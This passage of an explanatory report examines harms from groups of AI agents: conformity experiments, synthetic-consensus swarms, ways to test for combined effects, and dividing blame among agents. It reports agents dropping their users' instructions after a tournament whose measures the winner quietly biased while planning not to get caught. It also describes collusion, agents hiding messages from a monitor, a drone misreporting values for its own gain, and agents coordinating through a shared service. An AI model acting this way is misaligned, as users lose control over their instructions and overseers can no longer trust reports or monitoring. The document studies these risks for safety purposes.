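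In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament to see which language performed best. The Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. Nobody had asked those users whether performance should decide the question. One user might have chosen TypeScript because the team already knew it, which a performance test doesn't measure.

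The tournament was also less neutral than it looked. The Rust agent had considered which measures would seem fair to the other agents but probably favour Rust, and had reminded itself not to get caught choosing them for that reason. A user whose agent lost would have had grounds to object, but the agents had already agreed to the tournament.

Without asking, the agents could not know whether their users would agree to the tournament, and asking would have taken little effort compared with rewriting the program. There is still a reasonable case for the tournament. If the three users worked for one company and cared mainly about speed, they might have chosen the same test themselves. It would also have left them with a working program instead of four hours of sabotage.

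In many of the successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. Anthropic's definition of a truce includes these cases as well as cases where the agents settled the matter themselves, so the 98% figure does not measure how often the users got to decide.

The warehouse robots could also end their conflict without finishing their work. If two of the three left their shelves outside the corridor, the workers could get through, but two deliveries would not arrive. An inspector who checked only the corridor would think the problem was solved.

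Agents that agree easily can be useful in a shared codebase but harmful in a market, where customers benefit when sellers compete. Training agents only to get along better could therefore reduce sabotage but increase collusion. In a test like Anthropic's, it would be more useful to measure how often every user heard about the conflict before an agent dropped their instructions than how often the agents reached a truce.

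## Several agents influencing one person

Agents that agree with one another can also change what a person believes. Someone who asks one chatbot whether a food supplement works may ignore its answer, but buy the supplement if five chatbots recommend it. The person may yield because agreement looks like evidence, which psychologists call informational influence, or because being the only one who disagrees is uncomfortable, which they call normative influence. Repetition alone can also make a claim seem true.

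Agreement among agents is good evidence when they reached their answers separately. But copies of one model tend to agree anyway, for the reasons given earlier, and one operator can cheaply run as many copies as it likes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. An agent then supports the claim, and its support favours the claim by 3 to 1, meaning that the agent is three times as likely to say this if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent voice multiplies the odds by 3, so five of them give:

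final odds = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1

If the five voices are independent, the probability that they are right is 243/244, or 99.6%. If they are copies of one source, the last four add nothing to the first, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. A listener who mistakes the copies for independent voices will be wrong one time in 4 while expecting to be wrong one time in 244.

If this listener buys a supplement only when at least 90% sure that it works, no single agent could persuade them to buy it, but five copies together could. If the supplement turned out to be harmful, all of the harm would come from the agents' combined effect.

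In practice, the listener often doesn't know whether the voices share a source. Suppose each is right 75% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that all five are copies. The odds after all five support the claim are then:

(0.9 × 0.75⁵ + 0.1 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.25⁵ + 0.1 × 0.25) ≈ 11 to 1

| What the listener hears | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Five independent voices | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
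| Five voices, 10% chance of copies | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Five voices, 50% chance of copies | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| Five copies | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A small suspicion of copying matters this much because unanimity is a sign of copying. Copies always agree, whereas five independent agents of this quality would all agree only about 24% of the time.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Two copies of one model that read different documents may provide more independent evidence than two unrelated models that both rely on one web page.

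### One, three or five agents

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) was an early experiment on whether people yield to groups of agents. Participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which they knew were AI. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone got the same scripted arguments, whether one agent gave them all or several took turns, so extra arguments can't explain the differences between groups of participants.

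When the agents disagreed with participants, opinions in the three-agent group moved 0.51 points towards the agents on a six-point scale, while opinions in the one-agent group moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suspect that five opponents seemed so pushy that some participants resisted changing their minds, but they did not measure this. When the agents agreed with participants, views became more extreme with five agents than with three, though neither group differed significantly from the one-agent group.

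Participants also rated how much pressure they felt to agree, on a seven-point scale. On one topic, the average rose from 3.1 with one agent to 3.8 with five, and on the other it rose from 2.9 to 3.7. In written answers, one person in the one-agent group reported pressure, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One of them compared the five agents to a high school clique. Larger groups of agents did not make the arguments seem more accurate, so the agents seem to have influenced people mainly through pressure rather than the counting error above.

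Some of this pressure may have come from the staging. The agents praised one another's points, and participants recalled the host agent announcing that the others all agreed. Five chatbots that answered separately might create less pressure.

Younger participants seemed easier to influence. In the three-agent group, participants who were 20 years younger changed their opinions by about half a point more on one topic. In the five-agent group, they felt about 0.7 points more pressure, also on one topic. Several other comparisons showed no trend with age, so this result is tentative. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the other two, which could account for some of the extra pressure its members felt.

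The sample was small, with about 31 participants per group (94 in total according to the paper's introduction, 93 according to its methods section). Most participants came from Western countries, and the discussions took less than half an hour on average. The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size or duration.

### Children, adults and three small robots

Adults don't always yield to a group of machines. In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The correct answer was obvious, but people went along with the actors about a third of the time. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall.

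In one study, 60 adults had to pick the correct line, either alone, with three human actors or with three robots. The actors' wrong answers made the adults less accurate, but the robots' wrong answers did not. Among 43 children aged seven to nine, those who sat with the robots did worse than those who answered alone, but only when the robots were wrong. Of the wrong answers from children who sat with the robots, 74% matched the robots' answers, compared with the 50% expected if the children had picked between the two wrong lines at random.

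The study didn't include a group of children with human actors, so it can't show whether children conform more to robots or to other children. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots. Adults might find it harder to contradict a robot their own size.

Later studies have had mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), Brandstetter and colleagues also found that adults did not conform to robots, but Salomons and colleagues found that they did in a different version of the task. The difficulty of the question may explain some of the difference. In Asch's test, people can see the right answer, so the group's agreement gives them no useful information and can sway them only through social pressure. People who are unsure of the answer also have a reason to consider what others say.

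### When all the advisers agree

In a larger experiment with questions that people found hard, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026, *More Isn't Always Better*) had 260 participants judge 50 cases each, before and after seeing predictions from one, three or five AI advisers. Depending on the group, participants judged whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed date again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

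Three advisers helped more than one in two of the three tasks. For income, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. The number of advisers made little consistent difference to how much people relied on them, but agreement between the advisers mattered a great deal:

| Income task, three advisers | Advisers unanimous | Advisers split 2 to 1 |
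|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, majority right: participant switched | 90% | 46% |
| Participant right, majority wrong: participant held firm | 21% | 60% |

Unanimous advice made people give up right answers as well as wrong ones. People in this experiment had some reason to follow a unanimous panel, because the advisers were different statistical models and their agreement carried some information. That reason does not apply when the advisers are five copies of one model.

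In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people chat with three agents over four rounds. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when one opposed them and two supported them. In a third group, the two supporters changed sides one after the other. Participants' confidence rose later in this group but ended higher than in the group with one opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even without new information.

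They attribute the effects to the pattern of agreement, regardless of what the agents say. The design doesn't fully support this, because three opponents also present more arguments than one. Song and colleagues avoided this problem, but their sample was smaller and they used questions of opinion, for which Lee and Lee found weaker and less consistent effects.

Agents can also form a majority without arguing for anything. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents worked in random pairs for 40 rounds. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then read each other's description. When a third of the group were agents, they contributed 61% of the words the group settled on. When three quarters were agents, the group described the shape in geometric terms such as "triangle", whereas groups led by people used words like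 "rabbit".

The agents had this influence because their descriptions were similar from the start and changed less than people's did. People at first resisted phrases from partners they took for AI, but adopted them as they became the norm. The influence depended on the model, and agents running on a smaller version had less of it. The result may not extend to choosing a candidate, which is much more personal than describing a shape. In groups where only one member in eight was an agent, people led, and the group agreed more closely than people did without agents.

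### Artificial crowds in public debate

Operators of fake accounts can exploit the same tendencies while hiding that the accounts are connected. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes what the next generation of such accounts might do. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they post. Under this definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

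The main worry is a "synthetic consensus", in which a swarm's accounts introduce the same idea in different communities, each in the local style, and like one another's posts. Readers mistake this for independent agreement and may pass the idea on, so some of the support becomes real. Detectors usually look for accounts that behave alike, so they may miss a swarm that varies its wording and posting times. A swarm could also send one journalist or politician a flood of tailored abuse, and the target might withdraw from public life before anyone showed that a single operator was behind it.

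Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is a forecast. They point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. Few people visit those sites, and their main audience appears to be crawlers that collect text for language models. These cases show that propagandists use AI and mass duplication, but they don't show that a swarm has changed many voters' minds.

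There is also reason to doubt that it would. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, ran a campaign on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes the cost and speed limits of human staff. But making posts cheaper doesn't by itself get them to more people. The agents would also have to map communities and win followers in them, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

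The blog post *ai swarms and the myth of the online public square* makes a different objection, that social media never reflected majority opinion and that polls typically measure that opinion to within 2 to 4 percentage points. This is a good reason for journalists and governments not to judge public opinion from social media. It is less reassuring for ordinary users, who probably read comments more often than polls.

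The laboratory experiments don't establish the size of the effect either. They may overstate the effect of a single encounter, because participants had to pay attention to the agents, whereas social media users can scroll past them. They also didn't measure any effect of months of contact with the same friendly accounts.

### Agents that disagree

Because unanimity is persuasive, a service that uses several agents could have them present opposing views. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people still benefited from a panel of five when one adviser dissented, and they were less inclined to follow the majority blindly. But when the panel split 3 to 2, advice no longer improved accuracy. Disagreement also takes more effort to work through, so it suits a medical decision better than the choice of a restaurant.

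Agents may also reduce disagreement between people. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, placed people and AI participants in networks of 25, where they chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human ones. The researchers call this result preliminary. Less polarisation is not always an improvement, since people could have moved towards whatever view the AI participants tended to choose.

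An operator can stage a disagreement as easily as a consensus, for example by scripting both sides and giving one the weaker arguments. Lee and Lee warn that a system could include extreme opponents to provoke users into holding their existing views more firmly.

Some operators may want their agents to act as a united group for a good cause. Song and colleagues suggest that several agents could discourage smoking or heavy drinking more effectively than one. This would rely on the same social pressure as a manipulative campaign, so users should at least know that one organisation controls all the agents.

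### Disclosing a common source

A notice that all five messages come from one source would correct the counting error. In the earlier example, a reader who took it into account would lower their estimate from 99.6% to 75%. A label marking each message as AI-written doesn't correct the error, because a reader may still count five labelled messages as five opinions.

Such a notice should help most when people treat agreement as evidence, as some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did. One wrote that the majority seemed more correct after it had repeatedly presented a different view. The notice may help less against social pressure. Song and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to AI and did not find larger groups more convincing, yet three agents still shifted their opinions more than one did.

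Lee and Lee propose telling people whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and when they reuse the same evidence. They did not test these notices, but some of their participants suspected that the agents were coordinating and resisted them. This suggests that such information matters to people, although these participants formed the suspicion themselves and may already have disliked the message. The effect of a notice could also fade. In Chen and colleagues' shape-description experiment, people at first resisted apparent AI partners but later yielded to pressure to conform.

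A direct test would divide people into four groups. Three groups would read the same five messages, with either no label, an AI label, or a notice that one source wrote them all. The fourth would read just one of the messages. If the notice worked fully, the people who saw it would change their minds no more than those who read a single message.

Honest operators can provide such a notice, but the operator of a malicious swarm will not. The platform then has to infer that accounts belong together, and may wrongly flag a genuine campaign because many people are saying similar things at once. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm, but warn that swarms could file false reports to get their opponents labelled. Song and colleagues recommend limiting how many bots each organisation can run. A limit would reduce the pressure even on people who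 yield to groups they know are artificial, but to enforce it, a platform would have to work out which accounts belong to whom.

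## Testing for combined effects

Most of the experiments described so far recorded what a group of agents did. To find out how much of the harm comes from the agents acting together, researchers also have to run them separately.

### Running agents alone and together

The basic test has six steps:

1. Choose a harm to people and a unit for it, such as the minutes for which workers can't use a corridor.
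2. Measure how much of this harm occurs with no agents running.
3. Run each agent alone.
4. Run all the agents together, with the same people, tasks and starting conditions.
5. Repeat every run many times and take averages.
6. Calculate the combined effect.

The formula in the first section took the harm without any agents to be zero. In a real building it rarely is, so the experimenter has to subtract it from every measurement:

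combined effect = (harm together − background harm) − sum over all agents of (harm of each alone − background harm)

Suppose parked trolleys delay warehouse workers by 1 minute a shift, and a single robot running alone adds no delay. When all three robots are running, they meet in the corridor in one shift out of four and block it for 6 minutes. This adds an average of 1.5 minutes a shift, for a total of 2.5. The combined effect is (2.5 − 1) − (0 + 0 + 0) = 1.5 minutes a shift. An experimenter who didn't subtract the trolley delay would get 2.5 − (1 + 1 + 1) = −0.5, and might conclude that the robots cause less delay together than the sum of their separate delays.

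The test also needs enough runs. If the robots block the corridor in a quarter of shifts, an experimenter who watches five shifts has a 24% chance of seeing no blockage. If the true rate of harm were 26%, ten runs would all pass without harm 5% of the time. Ruling out a 1% rate with the same 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without harm.

It can be hard to isolate agents from one another. OpenAI meant each agent in its ExploitGym test to work alone, but the agents found one another through a shared service. Experimenters therefore have to check for shared files, accounts and services before treating runs as independent.

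### Changing one thing at a time

Once a combined effect appears, the experimenter can look for its cause by changing the number of agents, the links between them, or how similar they are. Adding agents one by one shows how many it takes to cause the harm. If the harm continues after the experimenter cuts off all messages, the agents may be affecting one another through the shared environment, or independently making the same mistake. Replacing some copies of a model with different models helps distinguish these two causes.

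Pierucci and colleagues suggest also varying the order in which agents act, what they remember and which of one another's outputs they can see. If changing one of these features changes the collective pattern, that feature is probably part of the cause. In the warehouse, an engineer could randomise the robots' departure times. If blockages became much rarer with the same three robots, it would be better to fix the schedule than to change the size of the fleet.

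The full method has five stages. Researchers name a risk, write down the local rules that might produce it, and simulate those rules to check whether they do. They then test remedies in the same simulation and compare the results with data from deployed systems. This comparison matters because a simulation can reproduce a real pattern through a different mechanism from the one that causes it in practice.

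### The cost of testing every group

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups of all sizes from one to ten. Testing each group in 30 one-hour runs would take 30,690 hours, or about three and a half years on one machine. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups.

Testing only pairs of agents takes much less work, but it misses any harm that occurs only when three or more agents act together. For example, the ventilation fans in the first section drown out the forklift's alarm only when all three run together.

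One of the simulations by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, has the same property. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each may request up to 8. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server multiplies each one by (20 / total requested)². When every active agent asks for the maximum, this rule gives:

| Active agents | Total requested | Each receives | Total received |
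|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 | 10 |

None of the ten pairs would show any sign of trouble, yet all five agents together get half of what the server could provide.

If the ten agents are identical and have the same job, only the size of the group matters, so ten tests, one for each group size, can replace 1,023. An experimenter can also save effort by testing the full group first and testing smaller groups only if harm appears. But this can miss a harm that another agent happens to prevent. For example, two robots that would collide may never meet while a third delays one of them, but they could collide when the third is out for repair.

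*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for groups of language-model agents. Its software tests 8 risks in each agent, 6 in each channel between two agents, and 6 in the run as a whole. Ten agents that can all message one another have only 90 one-way channels, so the number of tests stays manageable. The whole-run tests could catch a harm that needs three agents, but they would not identify which three. The software mostly plants attacks, such as a forged message, and asks a language model whether the agents handled them safely. This finds weaknesses, but it doesn't measure a combined effect because it doesn't compare agents acting alone with agents acting together.

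### Fifteen risks in simulation

Huang and colleagues' paper, published in March 2026, covers an unusually wide range of group failures. Its formal model of a group consists of the agents, the possible states of their environment, what each agent can do and observe, how actions change the environment, who can message whom at each moment, and what each agent is trying to achieve. A separate measure describes how well the whole system is doing, so the model can represent a system that fails even though every agent succeeds by its own standard. The model leaves out bystanders unless whoever defines that measure includes them.

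The paper simulates 15 risks in four groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Exploiting incentives | Tacit collusion; monopolising a queue; avoiding unattractive tasks; misreporting information; exploiting private information in a negotiation |
| Poor collective judgement | Following the majority; deferring to authority |
| Failing to adapt | Deadlock without an arbitrator; sticking to outdated instructions; not asking for clarification; duplicating work; abandoning assigned roles |
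| Other | Demanding too much of a shared resource; hidden messages; meaning lost as agents pass on information |

Huang and colleagues aim to keep the agents' roles, prompts and goals fixed while changing one feature of the interaction, such as who can see which messages. In one experiment, an agent divided a market report among three workers, and the researchers varied only whether the workers could also read the user's original request. Workers who could read it duplicated more of one another's work.

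The test of majority sway also makes a clean comparison between two mixes of agents. Ten agents argue about a phone that overheats. "Analysts" have read customer complaints and want to slow down the processor, while "engineers" have found a software bug and want to fix it, which is the right answer. A moderator that at first favours the right answer makes the decision. It switched to the wrong answer in all four runs with seven analysts and three engineers, and kept the right answer in all four runs with three analysts and seven engineers. If the mix of agents made no difference, a split this complete in the majority's favour would occur by chance about one time in 70.

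However, the moderator may have been influenced by the number of arguments rather than the number of analysts. Seven analysts write more than three do, so it read more arguments for the wrong answer. Some of the paper's other figures for this test must also be mistaken. It reports that 72.5% of the moderator's 16 outputs in one condition agreed with the majority, but no whole number out of 16 comes to 72.5%.

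In a related experiment, seven agents that relied on popular news sources and three that checked specialist ones discussed a false story about a revolutionary battery. The agent that summarised the discussion accepted the story in six of ten runs. The researchers tried only this mix of agents, so the result can't be attributed to the majority. A single agent with the same evidence might have accepted the story as often.

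The test of deference to authority had the most extreme result. Five agents in a chain planned treatment for a patient with pneumonia. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The last two agents settled on the correct plan in all ten runs when their prompts did not mention the doctor's standing, and on the wrong plan in all ten when their prompts emphasised it. In those latter runs, a real patient would have received the wrong drugs.

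### A nearly complete test

Huang and colleagues come closest to running an agent alone and then in a group in their experiment on ambiguous requests. One user wanted to visit Rhode Island to see the remains of the Colossus. GPT-4o on its own replied that the statue had stood on the Greek island of Rhodes and no longer exists. But when GPT-4o agents worked as a team, the planner suggested looking into the "mystery" of the Colossus at a local natural history museum, and a booking agent confirmed the tickets.

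There were four such requests. In three runs of each, by the researchers' count, the model working alone dealt with the ambiguity or error every time, while the teams never did. The researchers conclude that joining a team suppresses the model's ability to ask.

This conclusion goes a little too far, because the experiment changed two things at once. Unlike the model on its own, the planner had both colleagues and a prompt that gave it the job of writing an itinerary. An agent with that prompt and no colleagues might have made the same guess. Running the planner by itself would show whether the prompt was enough. The choice of model also matters, because the smaller GPT-4o mini sought clarification for only one of the four requests even on its own. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o for the main experiment.

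Other results have no baseline. In a simulated search mission, a drone that relayed map information to another misreported 72 of 128 values, often in ways that left the best squares for itself. But every run gave the drone a reason to compete, so nobody knows how many values it would have got wrong without that incentive. Advertisements that passed through three agents also strayed far from the technical report they were based on, with an average score of about 6.4 on a scale where 10 means fabrication. One advertisement dropped a warning against using a phone at the beach or pool, but a single agent writing the whole advertisement might have dropped it too.

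The experiments also had few runs. Three sellers that could exchange messages colluded in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised them to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient personality. Even if the personality had no effect, all three collusive runs in the last two conditions would fall in the group with the personality by chance one time in 12. In the hidden-message experiment, agents failed to smuggle a number past a monitor in all ten runs. This is only partly reassuring, because their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and the agents all ran on GPT-4o mini.

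### The attempted remedies

Huang and colleagues argue that instructions alone often fail to prevent these harms, and some of their results support this. In the treatment experiment, the prompts that praised the senior doctor also warned that authorities can be wrong, but the agents still followed him. On the shared server, agents used the server better when told to put its limit before their own work than when told the opposite, but they still asked for too much. Huang and colleagues also claim that agents may keep colluding after being warned not to, but none of their three collusion conditions included such a warning.

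Agents seemed to reach agreement much more often when a mediator proposed compromises. Three agents representing different cultural communities had to plan a festival, and a fourth summarised each round and scored how close they were to agreement. Only one of three runs reached the target score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers told the summarising agent to propose compromises as well, all three runs reached it. However, this agent was scoring the success of its own proposals, so an independent judge would give better evidence.

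The effect of a fee depends on which harm one measures. Three agents each need a processor for a 6-hour stage and then a 4-hour stage, but only 20 hours are cheap. An agent that finishes a stage can move another agent to the front of the queue. When moving another agent up was free, agents A and C tended to promote each other and both finished, while B did not. When it cost $80, the alliance soon broke up, and Huang and colleagues report fewer cases of monopoly.

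But only A finished its job under the fee. C completed one stage, and B needed 6 cheap hours when 4 were left. If nobody had jumped the queue, the three first stages would have used up 18 cheap hours, and no agent could have afforded its second stage at the prices in the experiment. The fee reduced monopoly but cut finished jobs from two to one. People who care about equal access will judge it differently from people waiting for the results.

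### Hazard analysis on paper

Before any agent exists, engineers can look for combined effects by starting from a harm and working back to the ways it could happen. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Its four steps, applied to the corridor, are as follows.

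The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. Here the losses are workers' time and, in a fire, possibly their lives, and the condition is a blocked corridor.

Next they draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Each robot takes commands from its own operator and reports on its own delivery. The diagram shows no link between the robots and no feedback to anyone about how many of them are in the corridor.

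They then take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. For "wait outside the corridor", there are four possibilities:

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| The command never comes | A robot enters while another is inside |
| It comes in the wrong situation | A robot stops inside, and the next one to enter blocks the way |
| It comes too late | The robot's shelf is already in the corridor |
| It ends too soon | The robot sets off before the other has left |

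Finally, the analysts look for causes. Perhaps no operator knows about the other robots. Two robots may both check the corridor, find it empty and enter at the same moment. Or a supervisor may see the blockage and press the emergency stop, which prolongs the harm by leaving both robots where they are.

A simulation of the corridor would reveal the fire risk only if its programmers had thought to include a fire. STPA starts with losses, so it prompts people to ask about fire. It can also show when nobody receives a piece of information, and it doesn't require access to the robots' software. The analysts don't need to check every subset of agents either. If they start with "more than 5 units of noise", they can work out from the fans' specifications that it takes three fans to produce that much.

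However, analysis on paper can't show how often the robots will meet, and it depends on what the analysts can imagine. Relying on imagination is a serious weakness with language-model agents, which can do far more than enter a corridor or wait. An analyst drawing a diagram of OpenAI's cybersecurity test would have had to realise that agents could turn a shared service into a message board.

*When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* (Help Net Security, January 2026) describes Agentology, a notation that researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany designed for diagramming interacting agents. The diagrams represent agents, people, subsystems and environments. Some show how these are connected, and others show how signals and behaviour change from one round to the next. The researchers use them to group risks by the pattern of interaction,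 whatever the model or industry. For instance, they look for agents that learn from one another's outputs until quality declines, and for small groups that gain influence over many others.

One of the two detailed scenarios concerns social welfare. Several agents assess people separately, but their assessments feed into later ones and over time form a lasting score that affects who gets help. A diagram can reveal this loop even if no office intended to create a score. A simulation might miss it by running for too short a time or by measuring only whether each assessment was accurate. The other scenario concerns an electricity grid with agents at household, regional, national and international levels. Both scenarios illustrate how such harms could develop, but neither is evidence that they have.

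### How far the results carry over

In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a scripted user supplies the task or the latest news, and no people take part. Real people would make some outcomes better and others worse. A traveller might notice the missing Colossus before paying for the trip, while warehouse workers in a hurry might try to squeeze between two shelves and get hurt. Experimenters eventually have to observe people to measure harm to them, at least in a supervised trial.

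Researchers also invent the incentives. In a simulated warehouse, a packing robot lost a tenth of a point for every second it stood idle. Robots running on Gemini 2.5 Flash left their post to fetch items in nine of ten runs. The researchers count this as a failure of the division of labour, though some managers would be pleased to have an idle robot help. Without the penalty, the robots might have stayed at their post.

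Robots running on GPT-4o mini never left their post in ten runs, so a test with only one vendor's model could have suggested that leaving is normal or that it doesn't happen, depending on the model. Several other experiments, including those on clarification and hidden messages, used only OpenAI models that were already old when the paper came out.

Agents will also meet others that did not exist when they were tested. Suppose a company has tested all 1,023 possible groups of its ten agents. Adding an eleventh agent creates 1,024 more. The company can prepare by including some unfamiliar agents that are difficult to work with in its tests, such as one that never replies or one that sends false information. But it can't test every case, so it also has to keep measuring harm after deployment.

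### What published evaluations cover

Public benchmarks for agent safety have multiplied since 2023. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) identified 40 of them and sorted the risks they address into ten categories. One category covers risks from interaction between agents, including collusion and cascading failures. But the researchers warn that the number of benchmarks in a category often overstates how thoroughly its risks have been tested.

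Li and colleagues also ran twelve models through four benchmarks to see whether a model that looks safe on one looks safe on the others. They found no evidence that it does. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The benchmarks covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals, but not groups of agents. If rankings differ this much for single agents, a good score on one of these tests is poor evidence that a model will behave well in a group.

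The survey covers published benchmarks, not developers' evaluations of their own models, so it can't show how many developers test groups before a release. Among the 2026 examples in earlier sections, Anthropic published several experiments on groups, including hidden-profile puzzles with a comparison to a single agent that had all the facts, while OpenAI designed ExploitGym for agents working alone. These examples show that a developer can test groups and publish the results, but two companies are too few to establish what is usual. Wang and colleagues wrote that standard tools for testing groups across different systems were still largely missing, which makes it harder for developers to produce results that outsiders can compare.

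## Dividing a joint harm among agents and their operators

A test can show that three robots together blocked a corridor for 6 minutes and that none would have done so alone, but it doesn't show how much of the blockage to attribute to each robot. An engineer needs to know this to decide which robots' plans to change, and a court may need to know it too, at least when the robots have different operators. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outsiders had a single operator to hold responsible, regardless of how the agents had divided the work.

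Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. With three large shelves in the corridor, removing any one robot leaves two, which are enough to block it. Under this test, then, none of the three robots counts as a cause, although the workers could have walked through if none of the robots had been there.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, gives an example of this problem. Three people each lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and it goes over. Any two of them together would have pushed hard enough to send it over, but one alone would not. The Restatement counts all three as causes of the loss. The same reasoning would make every robot a cause of the blockage, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 6 minutes.

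### The difference method and the Shapley value

The difference method turns the but-for test into a number:

share of an agent = H(all agents) − H(all agents except this one)

For three large shelves, each robot's share is 6 − 6 = 0, so the method assigns the 6 minutes to none of the robots. The method can also assign too much. The three ventilation fans drown out the forklift's alarm for 10 minutes, and switching off any one of them makes the alarm audible. Each fan's share is then 10 minutes, so the shares add up to 30 minutes for a harm that lasted 10.

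The Shapley value avoids both results. It comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the agents arrive one at a time, note how much harm each adds on arrival, and average this over every possible order:

share of an agent = total harm it adds across all orders / number of orders

Three robots can arrive in six orders. The first and third to arrive add nothing, and the second adds 6 minutes. Each robot comes second in two of the six orders, so its share is (2 × 6) / 6 = 2 minutes. With the fans, the last to arrive adds all 10 minutes, so each fan's share is 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

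These orders are imaginary, so the shares would still be equal even if a camera showed that robot A entered the corridor first and B followed it in. B's operator may have been careless to send a robot into an occupied corridor, but that is a separate matter from how much harm the robot can add.

If robot C now has a small shelf that workers can easily get past, A and B together still block the corridor for 6 minutes, and C makes no difference. The difference method assigns 6 minutes to A, 6 to B and none to C, for a total of 12. Under the Shapley value, A adds 6 minutes when it arrives after B, which happens in half of the orders, and B adds 6 minutes in the other half. Their shares are therefore 3 minutes each, and C's is zero.

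Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give a reason to divide blame by the Shapley value. They hold that the shares should add up to the total blame and that an agent's name should not affect its share. They also hold that if an agent contributes more to every possible group in one situation than in another, its share in the first should be at least as large. A 1985 theorem by H. P. Young shows that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

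The result still depends on whether robots or operators count as the agents. Suppose operator X runs two of the three robots with large shelves and operator Y runs the third. If each robot counts as an agent, X's share is 4 minutes and Y's is 2. If each operator counts as one agent, X's share is 6 minutes and Y's is zero. This is because X's two robots would have blocked the corridor without Y, while Y's robot would not have blocked it without X, so X adds 6 minutes whether it arrives first or second. X would argue for counting robots and Y for counting operators, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between the two.

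Dividing harm this way also requires knowing how much every possible group of agents would have done, and ten agents form 1,023 groups. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead estimates the shares by random sampling, in simulations where language-model agents take thousands of actions. It calculates a share for each action and adds up the shares to find which agents contributed most to an extreme event, and when.

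*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version of the Shapley value for far larger populations. Roughly, the method raises every agent's participation from zero to full at the same rate and adds up each agent's effect along the way. This should work better for a harm that grows smoothly, such as a lengthening queue, than for one that appears suddenly, such as a corridor blocked by one extra shelf.

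Sampling saves computing time but doesn't supply missing facts. After a real accident, people know what the whole group did. To estimate what each smaller group would have done, they have to use a simulation or run the agents again.

### Using blame to change the robots' plans

Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide a joint harm so that the robots can avoid it next time. Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty, a measure of the harm that all the plans would cause together. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, an algorithm called RECON divides it among the robots. Each robot then plans again, with a second objective of reducing its share as far as its task allows.

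RECON splits the penalty by comparing what happened with counterfactual states (ways things could have been). Each counterfactual changes only features that are relevant to the harm and that one robot controls. In the warehouse, that feature is the size of the robot's shelf. The robot's position stays fixed, because changing it would not show how much the large shelf contributed to the harm.

The calculation has two steps:

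score of a robot = ½ × (maximum penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty this robot could have achieved)

blame of a robot = joint penalty × its score / sum of all the scores

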